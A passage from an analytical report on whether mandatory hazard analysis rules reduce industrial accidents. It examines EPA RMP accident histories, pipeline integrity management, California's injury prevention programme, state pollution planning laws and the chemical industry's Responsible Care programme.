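Plants may also have changed what they reported. An operator would find it hard to omit an accident that forced a neighbourhood to evacuate, but has more discretion over whether a worker's injury or damage to the plant's own equipment is serious enough to include. Accidents with consequences fell by 245, and those whose only consequences were injured workers, on-site property damage or both accounted for 230 of that decline. All other accidents with consequences fell from 341 to 326, or by about 4 percent.

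Reporting habits can change injury figures a great deal. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite Friedman and Forst, who attributed 83 percent of a large national fall in recorded workplace injuries to changes in OSHA's record-keeping rules. After OSHA began to enforce its record-keeping rules more strictly in the 1980s, the recorded rate of injury and illness among makers of organic chemicals rose from 0.27 in 1985 to 0.40 in 1988. The work seems unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in three years.

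Some of the evidence goes against this explanation. Managers had wide discretion over what counted as significant property damage, yet accidents that caused only on-site damage barely fell, from 128 to 119. Accidents that injured workers and had some other consequence should be harder to leave out, and they fell by 23 percent. The researchers also read the descriptions of 85 accidents that plants had listed as having no consequences. They judged 58 correctly classified and 3 probably wrong, and could not decide about the other 24. They found no systematic bias, but with so many unclear cases they could have missed one.

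Another possibility is that plants had about as many releases as before but fewer people stood near them. Companies were moving operators into better-protected control rooms, automating work and employing fewer people close to hazardous equipment. These changes would reduce worker injuries but have little effect on property damage or harm to neighbours, which roughly matches the record. This explanation also accounts for the small change in damage-only accidents better than careless reporting does.

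Such a change would be a real gain in safety, and hazard analysis could have contributed to it, since a process hazard analysis must consider where the facility is sited. But a company might equally have automated a unit to save on wages, and the accident histories do not record the reason for the change.

Kleindorfer and colleagues also considered whether the plants had become more dangerous, in which case a modest fall in accidents would be a better result than it appears. They measured hazard by comparing the largest quantity of each listed chemical on site with the threshold at which the rule applies. A plant scores one point each time that quantity doubles above the threshold, and its total score is the sum across all its chemicals. The average score rose from 6.12 to 6.50, equivalent to a typical plant holding about 30 percent more of one chemical.

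The rule defines the worst case by the largest single vessel, so a plant that connects a second tank of the same size doubles its stock without changing its worst-case scenario. The average distance that a worst-case toxic release would reach fell slightly, from 3.05 to 2.98 miles.

Kleindorfer and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that because American chemical production was growing, accidents per unit of output must have fallen faster than accidents per plant. In the Federal Reserve figures they reproduce, average chemical production was about 10 percent higher in 2000–2004 than in 1996–1999. But much of the growth came from products such as medicines and soap, while production of basic chemicals, which include chlorine, was about the same in both periods. Many of the 10,446 plants were not chemical manufacturers but facilities such as farm suppliers and waterworks, whose output is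 of a different kind. The researchers had no production figures for individual plants, so they could not properly adjust for output.

The number of registered plants fell from 15,145 in the first round of filings to 12,065 in the second. Many plants had reduced their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer materials. Some waterworks replaced chlorine gas with another disinfectant. These changes may be among the rule's most useful effects, but the comparison of 10,446 plants misses them because it excludes plants that left the register. Other plants may have calculated their stocks differently or failed to file.

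The comparison also leaves out accidents so bad that the plant closed before its second filing. This could remove accidents from either period, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The evidence suggests that some of the fall was real, particularly in injuries to workers. Kleindorfer and colleagues conclude that changed reporting is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the fall, but their data can't show exactly how much. Even if the whole fall was real, the rule may not have caused it. In a separate analysis of the first filings, they found that companies with larger sales tended to have lower accident rates and companies with heavier debts tended to have higher ones. Both sales and debts can change over ten years for reasons unrelated to regulation.

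### The missing years before 1992

Even a full explanation of the fall in reported accidents between the two filings would not show whether the mandate reduced accidents, because the filings contain no data from before it took effect. The PSM standard made hazard analysis compulsory in 1992 but did not require plants to send OSHA accident data. The first accident histories under the RMP rule go back only to 1994, when the standard had been in force for two years and plants were partway through their initial PHAs.

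The Wharton–EPA study therefore compares an earlier period of compulsory hazard analysis with a later one. It may show that the quality of firms' analyses under the law (*q′*) improved over time, but it has no data on the quality they would have achieved without the law (*q*).

The nearest thing to an earlier figure is OSHA's estimate of 330 deaths a year in 1983–90, but it can't serve as a baseline. Spread over the 24,939 establishments that OSHA expected to regulate, it comes to about 13 deaths a year per 1,000 sites. The plants in the Wharton–EPA study reported about 0.6 a year per 1,000 sites in their first accident histories. If the two figures were comparable, the death rate would have fallen by about 95 percent within a few years, more than even OSHA had forecast.

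OSHA's estimate of deaths and the RMP accident histories almost certainly aren't comparable. OSHA used an adjusted database to estimate deaths from major accidents with hazardous materials in general. The RMP histories contain only accidents that plants themselves reported, from processes holding listed substances. They also cover thousands of small sites where fatal accidents are rare, and the study left out plants that had closed. The difference in what the two sources count could be much larger than any effect of the standard.

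### Accidents since 2016

EPA published newer figures in 2024, when it tightened the RMP rule. It valued the damage from accidents in 2016–2020 at $2.70 billion, or $5.54 million per accident, which implies about 490 accidents. Its valuation of the deaths implies 18 deaths, all on site.

| Accidents in the years | Plants | Accidents | Accidents per 100 plants over five years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
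| 1994–2000 (first filing) | 10,446 | 1,139 | 10.9 | 32 |
| 1999–2005 (second filing) | 10,446 | 894 | 8.6 | 47 |
| 2016–2020 | 11,740 | about 490 | about 4.2 | 18 |

The dates in the first two rows are approximate because each plant reported accidents from the five years before its own filing. Those rows follow a fixed group of plants, while the last row covers every plant with a current plan, so part of the difference may reflect a change in the kinds of plant on the register. Even so, the accident rate in 2016–2020 was about half the rate in the second filing, which is too large a difference to dismiss.

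Changes in federal law can't easily explain the timing of the apparent fall in accidents since 2005. The prevention duties in the RMP rule stayed largely the same between the second filing and 2016. EPA added new ones in 2017 and removed most of them in 2019. If the fall is real, either the old duties took many years to have their full effect or something else was making plants safer. Both are plausible. A plant that revalidates its PHA every five years has several chances to correct what the first team missed, but it also buys better instruments and replaces old equipment, which it would have done even without the rule.

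The record for 2016–2020 is incomplete too. A plant that closes after an accident, or removes the regulated chemical, may never have to report it. EPA cites the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, where a fire and explosions in June 2019 released hydrofluoric acid. The refinery deregistered the process before its next report was due, so one of the most serious accidents of the period is missing from the database. EPA also expects that some plants reported late. Omitting a few severe accidents would barely affect the accident count but could greatly reduce the recorded damage.

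Only 382 plants, about 3 percent of those on the register, reported an accident in 2016–2020. Refineries and chemical manufacturers make up 14 percent of the plants, but EPA attributes 42 percent of the accidents and about 83 percent of the cost to them. Their accident rate was more than four times that of the other plants. These two industries also include many of the companies with the longest experience of hazard analysis. Their processes are more dangerous, so comparing plants that analyse their hazards with plants that don't could wrongly suggest that hazard analysis causes accidents.

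### The dispute over the 2024 rule

In 2017 EPA required some plants to study safer technologies, look for the root causes of accidents and hire third-party auditors. In 2019, under a different administration, it withdrew most of these requirements and relied more on enforcing existing ones. Its 2024 rule brought back versions of all three and added others. In 2026 it proposed to weaken the requirements again.

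EPA's main argument in 2024 was that serious accidents "continue to occur". It said the 2019 approach acts mostly after an accident, while its 2024 approach prevents accidents. The Clean Air Act calls for "reasonable regulations" that prevent accidents "to the greatest extent practicable". EPA reads this to mean that it should choose the reasonable approach that protects people most.

Continuing accidents are weak evidence about the existing rule, because accidents would continue under almost any rule, including a very good one. To measure the rule's effect, EPA would have had to compare the number of accidents with the number that would have happened without the rule, which it did not attempt. It also made no forecast like those of 1992 and 1996. It expected the new duties to prevent "a portion of future damages" but said it could not quantify how much.

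The costs were easier to estimate. EPA put them at $257 million to $297 million a year, depending on how it discounted future spending, compared with about $540 million a year in damage from accidents. Counting only the damage EPA could value, the rule would have to prevent about half of it to pay for itself. About two-thirds of the cost was for adopting safer technology, a type of requirement that some states already had. The initial study of alternatives accounted for only about 7 percent. On these estimates, adopting a safer option costs much more than identifying one, so a firm could do the analysis voluntarily and still resist the changes.

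EPA replied that its $540 million figure leaves out a lot, including lost production, emergency services and the fall in value of nearby homes. A study by Guignet and colleagues, which EPA cites, found that accidents with off-site consequences reduced the value of nearby homes by 2 to 3 percent for about a decade. The loss around 661 plants totaled $39.5 billion.

These omissions affect the case for a mandate as well as the total. About 84 percent of the damage that EPA did value was to the plants' own property, which companies already have good reason to protect. The loss to homeowners falls on people who have no say in how a plant is run.

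EPA also gave weight to disasters larger than any in 2016–2020. It valued the deaths, injuries and property damage of the 1989 Phillips explosion at about $2 billion. Preventing one such accident a decade would cover 70 to 80 percent of the new rule's cost over that period, before counting any smaller accidents prevented. But accidents on this scale are too rare for the accident record to show whether the rule would prevent that many.

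The accident rate halved after 2005 without major new federal duties, which suggests that plants can improve without them. Someone who wants to weaken the rule can therefore argue that its extra cost looks unnecessary. Supporters of the rule can reply that the decline shows regulation works and that the remaining accidents are still expensive. The evidence supports the first argument better, but it does not support removing the older duties, which were in force the whole time. It also does not show that those duties caused the decline.

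### Seveso reports and the British offshore record

European accident records have similar problems. The Seveso Directive of 1982 required governments to report major accidents to the European Commission, so the shared record began with the mandate. Versions adopted in 1996 and 2012 changed which sites the directive covered, and the EU gained many members over the same decades. The number of reports in a given year therefore depends on the directive's coverage, the EU's membership, and how thoroughly each government reports, as well as on safety.

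In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations made in 1992 required operators of British offshore platforms to submit them. Systematic records of oil and gas leaks on these platforms also date from 1992, so they can show whether leaks became less common under the regulations, but there is no equivalent series from earlier years to compare them with.

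Records of deaths go back further, but Piper Alpha dominates them. Almost any period after 1988 would look safe compared with one that includes it, even without safety cases. At about the same time, Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, and required emergency valves that can stop oil and gas flowing from pipelines to a burning platform. An improvement after 1992 could be due to any of these changes, or to operators voluntarily checking their own platforms because of Piper Alpha.

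## Comparisons with firms outside the mandate

Comparing accident counts before and after a law can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the same years, but most of those changes also affect firms the law doesn't cover. If accidents at those firms fall as fast as at covered firms, the law probably had little effect on accidents.

Researchers often make this comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in each group and subtract one change from the other. The figures below are invented.

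| | Accidents before the law | Accidents after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants the law covers | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Plants it does not cover | 120 | 100 | −20 |

Accidents fell by 30 at the covered plants and by 20 at the others, so the law's estimated effect is 10 fewer accidents. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate then depends on whether the analyst assumes that, without the law, accidents would have fallen by the same number in both groups or by the same percentage. The estimate of 10 assumes the same number. If the analyst assumes the same percentage, the covered plants would have had about 83 accidents without the law, and the estimate rises to 13.

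Comparing covered plants with plants outside the mandate suits this question because some uncovered plants will analyse their hazards voluntarily. Their accident record therefore reflects voluntary practice as it changes, including any changes that customers or insurers start to demand after the law passes. A researcher can estimate the mandate's added effect without knowing which plants already performed analyses, but still needs a survey to learn whether the gain came from plants that started performing them or from plants that improved their existing ones.

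Comparing firms covered by the mandate with firms outside it assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the law. Legislators often act after a run of bad accidents, and accident rates usually fall afterwards whether they act or not. A state that passes one safety law may also enforce its other laws more strictly. Both make the law look more effective than it is. The law can also look less effective than it is, because it may lead firms in the comparison group to improve too. A company with plants on both sides of a state border may use the same procedures at all of them, and a firm outside the law may start analysing its hazards because it expects to be covered next.

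### State laws on planning for toxic chemicals

The most useful study of this kind concerns pollution. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws similar to the Massachusetts planning law. Each plant had to plan how to reduce the risk from toxic chemicals, but it could choose its own goals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which a 1986 law created as a public record of releases.

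Bennear examined the total weight of chemicals that plants released, the number of chemicals they reported, and whether they did more to prevent pollution. The number of chemicals is a useful check on the weight because a plant reports a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. A plant can therefore look cleaner by using slightly less of several chemicals and dropping them from its report.

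Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means using or producing less of a chemical, for example by switching solvents. Scholars who cite the study usually put the difference in releases at about 30 percent and report that it faded after roughly six years.

That is a large effect for a law that let plants set their own goals. It is an estimate of what the law added, because plants in the other states could plan voluntarily and faced the same pressure from public disclosure. The effect of planning itself could be larger. Suppose half of all plants would have planned without a law, and the law changed nothing at those plants. Planning would then have to cut a plant's releases by about 46 percent for the law to reduce average releases by 30 percent. The release data do not record which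 plants had voluntary plans, so nobody can calculate the real figure from them.

The fading has at least two possible explanations. Plants may have done the cheap projects first and then run out of ideas. In that case, a planning law works once and afterwards produces mostly paperwork. Or plants in other states may have caught up. The difference would then shrink even though the covered plants kept all of their improvement, and the law would have brought the reductions forward by a few years. A regulator deciding whether to keep an old planning law would need to know which of these happened.

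The main weakness is that states chose whether to pass these laws. A state whose voters care about pollution may have had other policies that cut releases, and following the same plants over time controls only for differences between states that stay constant. Plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring by regulators could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous per kilogram than others.

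It is less clear whether the result applies to accidents. Coglianese and Lazer treat pollution prevention, food safety and chemical accidents as three cases of the same regulatory strategy, which is a reason to expect some similarity. But a plant releases chemicals every day, and its managers can measure how much. If they change a solvent, they see the effect in next year's report and often in the purchasing bill. Managers who install a flow switch on a reactor may never learn whether it prevented an accident. About 97 percent of the plants under the RMP rule reported no accident in 2016–2020, so most would have had the same record whether their hazard analyses were excellent or poor.

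Bennear's study is therefore good evidence that mandatory planning can change what firms do, even when they could already plan voluntarily and the public could see the results. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on explosions, although a plan that leads a plant to keep less of a dangerous chemical on site reduces both routine leaks and the size of the worst possible accident.

### Hazard analysis in food plants

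Food regulation should allow similar comparisons, because the United States made HACCP compulsory for different plants at different times. The Department of Agriculture's rule for meat and poultry began to apply to plants with 500 or more employees in January 1998, to most smaller plants a year later, and to the smallest in January 2000. Smaller plants could therefore serve as a comparison group for large ones during 1998. The Food and Drug Administration also phased in its juice rule by firm size. Its seafood rule applied to processors of every size from December 1997, so there were no similar American processors outside the mandate to compare them with.

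The best-known results for meat and poultry are before-and-after figures. A national survey in the mid-1990s found Salmonella on about 20 percent of broiler chickens, and the department's tests in the first years of HACCP found it on about 11 percent. The two figures come from different kinds of sample, because the survey was meant to represent national production and the later tests checked whether particular plants complied.

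Even if the fall is real, hazard analysis may not have caused it. The same rule limited how often Salmonella could turn up in a plant's samples, and the department tested for it. A plant that kept failing risked losing its government inspectors, without whom it could not legally operate. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the rule introduced performance-based regulation (the Salmonella limit) and management-based regulation (the hazard analysis) on the same day. Many plants plausibly did the hazard analysis mainly on paper and focused on passing the tests, since the department later found incomplete analyses at most of the plants it reviewed.

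Voluntary use of HACCP before the mandate was probably uneven. HACCP grew out of work by Pillsbury and NASA on food for astronauts, and some large companies used it long before any law required it. After hamburgers from Jack in the Box caused a fatal outbreak of E. coli in 1993, big buyers also began to ask more of their suppliers. The mandate reached large meat plants first, and these were probably the most likely to have adopted HACCP already. A comparison of large and small plants in 1998 would therefore tend to understate the mandate's effect on plants that had not used HACCP before.

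Voluntary practice matters even more for juice. Producers already pasteurised most American juice before the rule took effect, so the rule could prevent illness mainly among people who drank the small unpasteurised share. The rule also required producers to treat juice to reduce the most relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. A fall in illness from juice might be due to that treatment, which a regulator could have required without also requiring a hazard analysis.

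### California's injury prevention programmes

California has required all employers to run an injury and illness prevention programme since 1991. Employers must survey the workplace regularly, correct the hazards they find, tell employees about risks, train them and investigate injuries. The surveys are far simpler than a HAZOP, but the duty has the same structure as the PSM standard.

*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, used several sets of injury data. It included inspections up to 2006 for which the employer's injury rates before and after the visit were available. The sample covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but not construction or farming, which are among the more dangerous kinds of work.

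The results depended on what inspectors looked for, according to RAND's summary in Medical Xpress, *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

| What the inspector cited | Share of inspections | Injuries in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to train workers, find and correct hazards, or investigate injuries | about 5% | Fell by more than 20% on average |
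| Only the lack of a written programme | about 20% | No evidence of a reduction |
| No violation of the programme rule | about 75% | – |

A 20 percent fall means about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. Most estimates put the value of preventing a work injury at $15,000 to $50,000, while the average penalty for having no written programme was $150. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large" and thought they were limited mainly because inspectors often checked only the employer's document.

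Part of the fall could be chance. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone was recently hurt there, and injury rates tend to drift back towards normal after a bad year. But employers who lacked only the written programme had also just been inspected, and the researchers found no similar benefit among them. The workplaces with more serious citations may still have started with higher injury rates, which would have given them more room to improve. The summary gives no margin of error for the 20 percent figure.

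The table also helps explain why the law had so little visible effect statewide. If the serious citations reduced injuries by 20 percent at 5 percent of inspected workplaces and nothing changed at the rest, average injuries across inspected workplaces would fall by about 1 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the programme had lowered California's workplace fatality rate. Because deaths are rare, the researchers could easily have missed a small improvement, though probably not one as large as OSHA once forecast for the PSM standard.

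The study contains little information on how many employers had such programmes before 1991, but it does record compliance afterwards. Employers usually complied after a citation, but inspectors found violations on first visits as often in 2007 as in 1993. So after 16 years, the law had apparently not spread good practice much beyond the employers that inspectors had already visited. Either many employers had never heard of the duty or the prospect of a small fine did not worry them.

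This is some of the most relevant evidence available for firms that already have a hazard analysis on file. The benefit appeared where an inspector found that an employer wasn't doing the work, but not where an employer only had to write a document. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this result for firms that study their hazards but don't carry out the remedies.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* reports a similar pattern without a mandate. Joining the programme had only a weak and inconsistent association with injury rates, which is unsurprising because enrolment alone is unlikely to prevent many injuries. Firms that went on to complete their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases. However, these firms may have been better run to begin with, and some may have learned to handle injury claims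 so that fewer counted as lost time.

### Gas pipelines in populated areas

American gas pipelines appear well suited to this comparison. Since February 2004, companies that run transmission lines, the large high-pressure pipes that carry gas over long distances, have had to run "integrity management" programmes wherever a line passes through a populated "high consequence area". They must identify what could make the pipe fail, estimate the risk, inspect or test the pipe and repair the defects. About 7 percent of the onshore network lies in such areas. The other 93 percent can serve as a comparison group, and it often includes other stretches of the same company's line.

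In *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, tried to use this difference. But the pipeline regulator only began publishing the mileage of covered lines in 2010, six years after the rule took effect. Nobody can calculate those lines' incident rate before 2010 from its reports, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. The NTSB could only compare covered and uncovered lines between 2010 and 2013. The rates below come from its counts of incidents and miles.

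| Cause of incident | Covered lines: incidents per 1,000 miles a year | Uncovered lines: incidents per 1,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, or failure of the pipe material or a weld | 0.06 (5 incidents) | 0.09 (95 incidents) |
| All other causes | 0.46 (37 incidents) | 0.21 (238 incidents) |
| Total | 0.53 (42 incidents) | 0.30 (333 incidents) |

The covered lines had a much higher total incident rate. The rule covers these lines because they are in populated areas, where people dig more and a leak is more likely to injure someone or damage enough property to count as an incident, so the higher rate doesn't show that integrity management causes accidents.

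NTSB found the causes of the incidents more encouraging. The required inspections mainly detect corrosion and defects in pipes or welds, which caused 12 percent of incidents on covered lines and 28 percent on other lines. NTSB took this difference as a sign that the inspections work. But the percentage is low on covered lines mostly because other incidents are so common there. The rate of corrosion and material failures was only about a quarter lower on covered lines than on other lines. At the other lines' rate, covered lines would have had about seven such incidents in four years instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

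The inspections may well prevent failures, because they find defects that companies then repair, but the incident counts are too small to show it. NTSB's broader finding, that it had no evidence of an overall fall in incidents on covered lines, is safer. Equipment failures and damage from digging were the most common causes on those lines, and the mandated inspections do little to prevent either, although the rule requires companies to consider every kind of threat.

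The national trend doesn't show whether the rule worked either. Significant incidents (those that kill someone, put someone in hospital or cost more than a set amount) rose from an average of 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in 1994–2003 to 0.19 in 2004–2013. This rise is weak evidence against the rule because, as NTSB points out, the rate had already been rising before 2004 and then levelled off, and price changes may have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold. The rule can't explain much of the levelling off, because covered lines had only 11 percent of all incidents in 2010–2013. Even if the rule had halved incidents on those lines, the national total would have been only about 10 percent lower than without it.

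Uncovered lines are also an imperfect comparison group because tools sent to inspect covered pipe can also pass through uncovered pipe. Before a line ruptured near Palm City, Florida, in 2009, its operator had run inspection tools through a 56.8-mile section that included several high consequence areas. The section also included the part that later failed, which the operator had wrongly left out of its programme. The tools could not reliably detect the type of crack that caused the rupture. But when tools do find defects in uncovered pipe, the rule makes that pipe safer too, so the comparison understates the rule's benefit.

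Three connected pipelines ran close together near Sissonville, West Virginia. Two were in high consequence areas, where the mandate applied, and the operator inspected them from the inside and found corrosion that needed repair. The third was outside the mandate, and the operator had not inspected or pressure-tested it since 1988. In December 2012 it ruptured because of corrosion and destroyed three houses. This is a single case, but it is a rare comparison of what one company did with and without the mandate, on neighbouring pipes that it had good reason to suspect of the same problem.

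Some companies did more than that voluntarily. The government ran pilot programmes on pipeline risk management and inspection in the late 1990s, and the 2004 rule incorporates an industry standard. Neither fact establishes how many miles companies were already inspecting voluntarily, so the baseline is unknown for pipelines too.

### Does more enforcement help?

Every pipeline company must follow the rules, but some face more inspections and penalties than others. Stafford (2013), in *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?*, studied the 344 companies with at least 100 miles of pipeline, including lines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. These companies had more than 90 percent of all pipeline incidents in 2006–2011. Stafford tested whether the enforcement a company faced in 2006–2008 predicted its record in 2009–2010, controlling for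 its earlier record, the length and type of its pipelines and other characteristics.

More federal inspections did not predict a better record on any of the six outcomes, and larger proposed penalties predicted a worse record on several. A company had about 1.3 more incidents for each additional $1 million in proposed penalties, with a standard error of 0.6. This is probably because regulators fine companies with serious problems, and those problems persist. Stafford tried to avoid this bias by using earlier enforcement to predict later performance, but acknowledges that the method may not remove it.

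The results for formal enforcement cases were more hopeful. Companies that had faced more cases later had fewer injuries, less property damage and smaller spills, though slightly more incidents. Each extra case was associated with 0.18 fewer injuries over two years (standard error 0.08).

One explosion may explain much of that result. In 2010 only seven of the 344 companies reported injuries, and one of them reported 51 of the roughly 64. That company was almost certainly the one whose pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, that September, killing eight people. The pipeline lay entirely within California, so a state agency oversaw it. If the company had faced few federal cases for that reason, the explosion alone could make federal cases look protective.

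Stafford therefore provides little support for simply sending more inspectors, a main aim of the law Congress passed after San Bruno. The study also tests enforcement in general, not integrity management. It does not contradict the California evaluation, which found that the type of inspection mattered, because a count of inspections does not distinguish an hour with the paperwork from a week in the field.

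### Places that already required safer-technology reviews

New Jersey, Massachusetts and Contra Costa County in California required some plants to study safer alternatives before EPA made this a federal requirement in 2024. A plant might consider storing less chlorine, for example, or replacing it with something less toxic. Such a study is a form of hazard analysis, and EPA's comparison of accident rates in these places with rates elsewhere became part of the dispute over its rule.

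Comparing states with and without a safer-technology law is reasonable in principle, but there are too few accidents to give either side of the dispute much support. Based on EPA's figures for 2016–2020, a state with 100 typical plants would average about four accidents in five years. If the law halved that to two, a state without it would still have about a one-in-five chance of recording two accidents or fewer, and a state with it would have about a one-in-six chance of recording four or more.

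Differences in the mix of plants also distort comparisons. Refineries and chemical manufacturers have far more accidents than other plants, so an area with only those two types would have about three times the national accident rate even if its plants were as safe as similar ones elsewhere. Contra Costa has several refineries, so comparing it with the whole country would make its rules look ineffective or even harmful. A fair test would compare its refineries with refineries elsewhere, but that leaves even fewer accidents to count.

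The local laws also differ in what they require. Massachusetts doesn't make plants carry out their plans, so its law is a weak test of a rule that makes some plants adopt safer technology. Large companies may already have been reviewing safer options in every state, in which case a local law would add little even if the reviews prevented accidents. The accident reports don't show which plants had done these reviews.

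### The National Academies' review

For the 2018 National Academies report, an expert committee reviewed the research on regulation, heard from regulators and companies in industries such as pipelines, aviation, chemicals and nuclear power, and carried out case studies of pipelines and offshore drilling in North America and the North Sea. In a 2019 presentation of the report for the Transportation Research Board, committee member Cary Coglianese described a "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" on the strengths and weaknesses of different types of safety regulation.

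One reason is that disasters are rare. Another, the committee found, is that people use the label "performance-based" for different kinds of regulation. Some mean a rule that sets a required result, while others mean one that requires a management system. An evaluation of a "performance-based" rule may therefore have nothing to do with hazard analysis, which makes it hard to build on earlier studies.

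The Transportation Research Board committee also concluded that a rule's performance depends on the problem, the industry and the regulator as well as on the type of rule. If so, Bennear's result for toxic releases may not apply to refineries, and the weak results for pipelines don't prove that a similar duty would fail elsewhere. The committee advised regulators to choose rules that suit the hazard and the firms and that their own staff can enforce, and it did not recommend one type of regulation over the others.

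## Voluntary programmes that became compulsory

Trade associations and governments have sometimes made a safety programme compulsory after many firms had joined it by choice. These cases bear most directly on what a mandate adds, because few firms start from nothing when the programme becomes compulsory. In the formula for the added effect, *v* is close to 1, so nearly all of any improvement has to come from firms improving the analyses they already do. The best-studied case is in the American chemical industry.

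### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. A company could avoid the programme by staying out of the association. Members agreed to follow its principles and six codes of management practice, including one on process safety.

Chemical companies had a shared reason to act. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and that this effect shrank once the industry set up its own programme. But a company could benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing much of the work itself.

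For years, almost nobody outside the companies checked whether they complied. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners called again in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. The association never expelled a member for failing to comply.

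How a firm handles a stranger's phone call is a poor measure of its process safety, and the programme put pressure on managers in other ways. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, each chief executive had to sign an annual report to the association on the company's safety record. At quarterly regional meetings, executives from leading firms pressed those from firms that lagged behind, and plants had to audit themselves. This pressure could make senior managers pay attention to hazards their engineers already knew about.

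### Accidents at member plants, 1988–2001

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compared member plants with other chemical plants, using a database of 2,963 plants. They counted accidents that employers had to report to OSHA, which were those that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, and the others had 1.12.

Members looked worse partly because they already differed from non-members before joining. A firm with dangerous processes has more reason to join a safety programme, while a well-run firm may join because it already meets the codes. The researchers could adjust for size, union membership, past inspections and several other characteristics, but not for everything that led a firm to join.

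They therefore looked for something that affected whether a firm joined but had no other connection with accidents, which economists call an instrument. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law required plants to cut whether or not they joined. A firm with a high share would have to pay for most of the programme's pollution code anyway, so it had more reason to join for the publicity. The equipment that burns or absorbs these fumes should not affect whether a reactor explodes. If firms that joined for this reason had fewer accidents, the programme would be the likely cause.

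| Type of accident | Estimated rate at member plants without the programme | Estimated rate with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 69% |
| Process safety accidents, and those in which OSHA cited breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | Not significant |

The rates are per 100 plants a year. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually apply.

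The sizes also can't both be right. Every accident in the second row is also counted in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 accidents of that kind and only 4.31 in total. The two rows come from separate models, and at least one must be badly wrong about what would have happened without the programme. Matching member plants with similar non-members instead gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 30 percent. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching can only account for differences that appear in the data.

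A further problem is that the instrument could plausibly affect membership in either direction. Li and colleagues used the same share of hazardous pollutants but expected the opposite effect, because a firm already paying for pollution controls may not want the costs of another programme. In a 2017 appendix to their later article, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, they report several models in which firms with a higher share were less likely to be members. The two studies cover different years, so both could be right, but the ambiguity makes the estimate less convincing because it depends on knowing why firms joined.

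The appendix also applies Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model to accidents in 1995–2004. It shows no significant benefit from membership in those years, and the estimated effect is an increase in accidents. Li and colleagues suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other plants caught up.

The law may have helped non-members catch up with members of Responsible Care. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), cites an estimate that government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. The PSM standard and the RMP rule were both issued between those years. If they made non-members start doing what members already did, the members' advantage should have shrunk.

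An effective mandate would therefore narrow the gap between members and non-members, but there are other possible explanations for a narrower gap. Good practice might have spread to non-members anyway, or the members' early advantage might have been smaller than it seemed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pooled data from 1988 to 2001, so their results can't show whether the gap narrowed after 1992. Splitting the data at that year could test this, though there may be too few accidents before it.

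### When outside audits became compulsory

In June 2002 the association approved a requirement for third-party certification, a check by an outside body that a firm's management system meets a stated standard. Accredited auditors would visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its sites. The first round ran from 2005 to 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. To be certified, a company needed a system for setting safety goals and reviewing its progress, but it did not have to keep accidents below any set limit.

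Li and colleagues (2014) used this change for a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,460 facilities, 445 of which belonged to member firms, between 1995 and 2010. The study's yearly counts give the following averages.

| Facilities | Accidents a year, 1995–2004 | Accidents a year, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, with compulsory certification from 2005 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-members | 5.9 | 6.0 |

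The table shows no evidence that certification reduced accidents. After adjusting for inspections, penalties and fixed differences between facilities, the researchers estimated a statistically insignificant increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 facilities a year, with a standard error of 0.27. They also found no significant effect on fatal accidents or process safety accidents, and correcting for firms' decisions to join did not change the conclusion.

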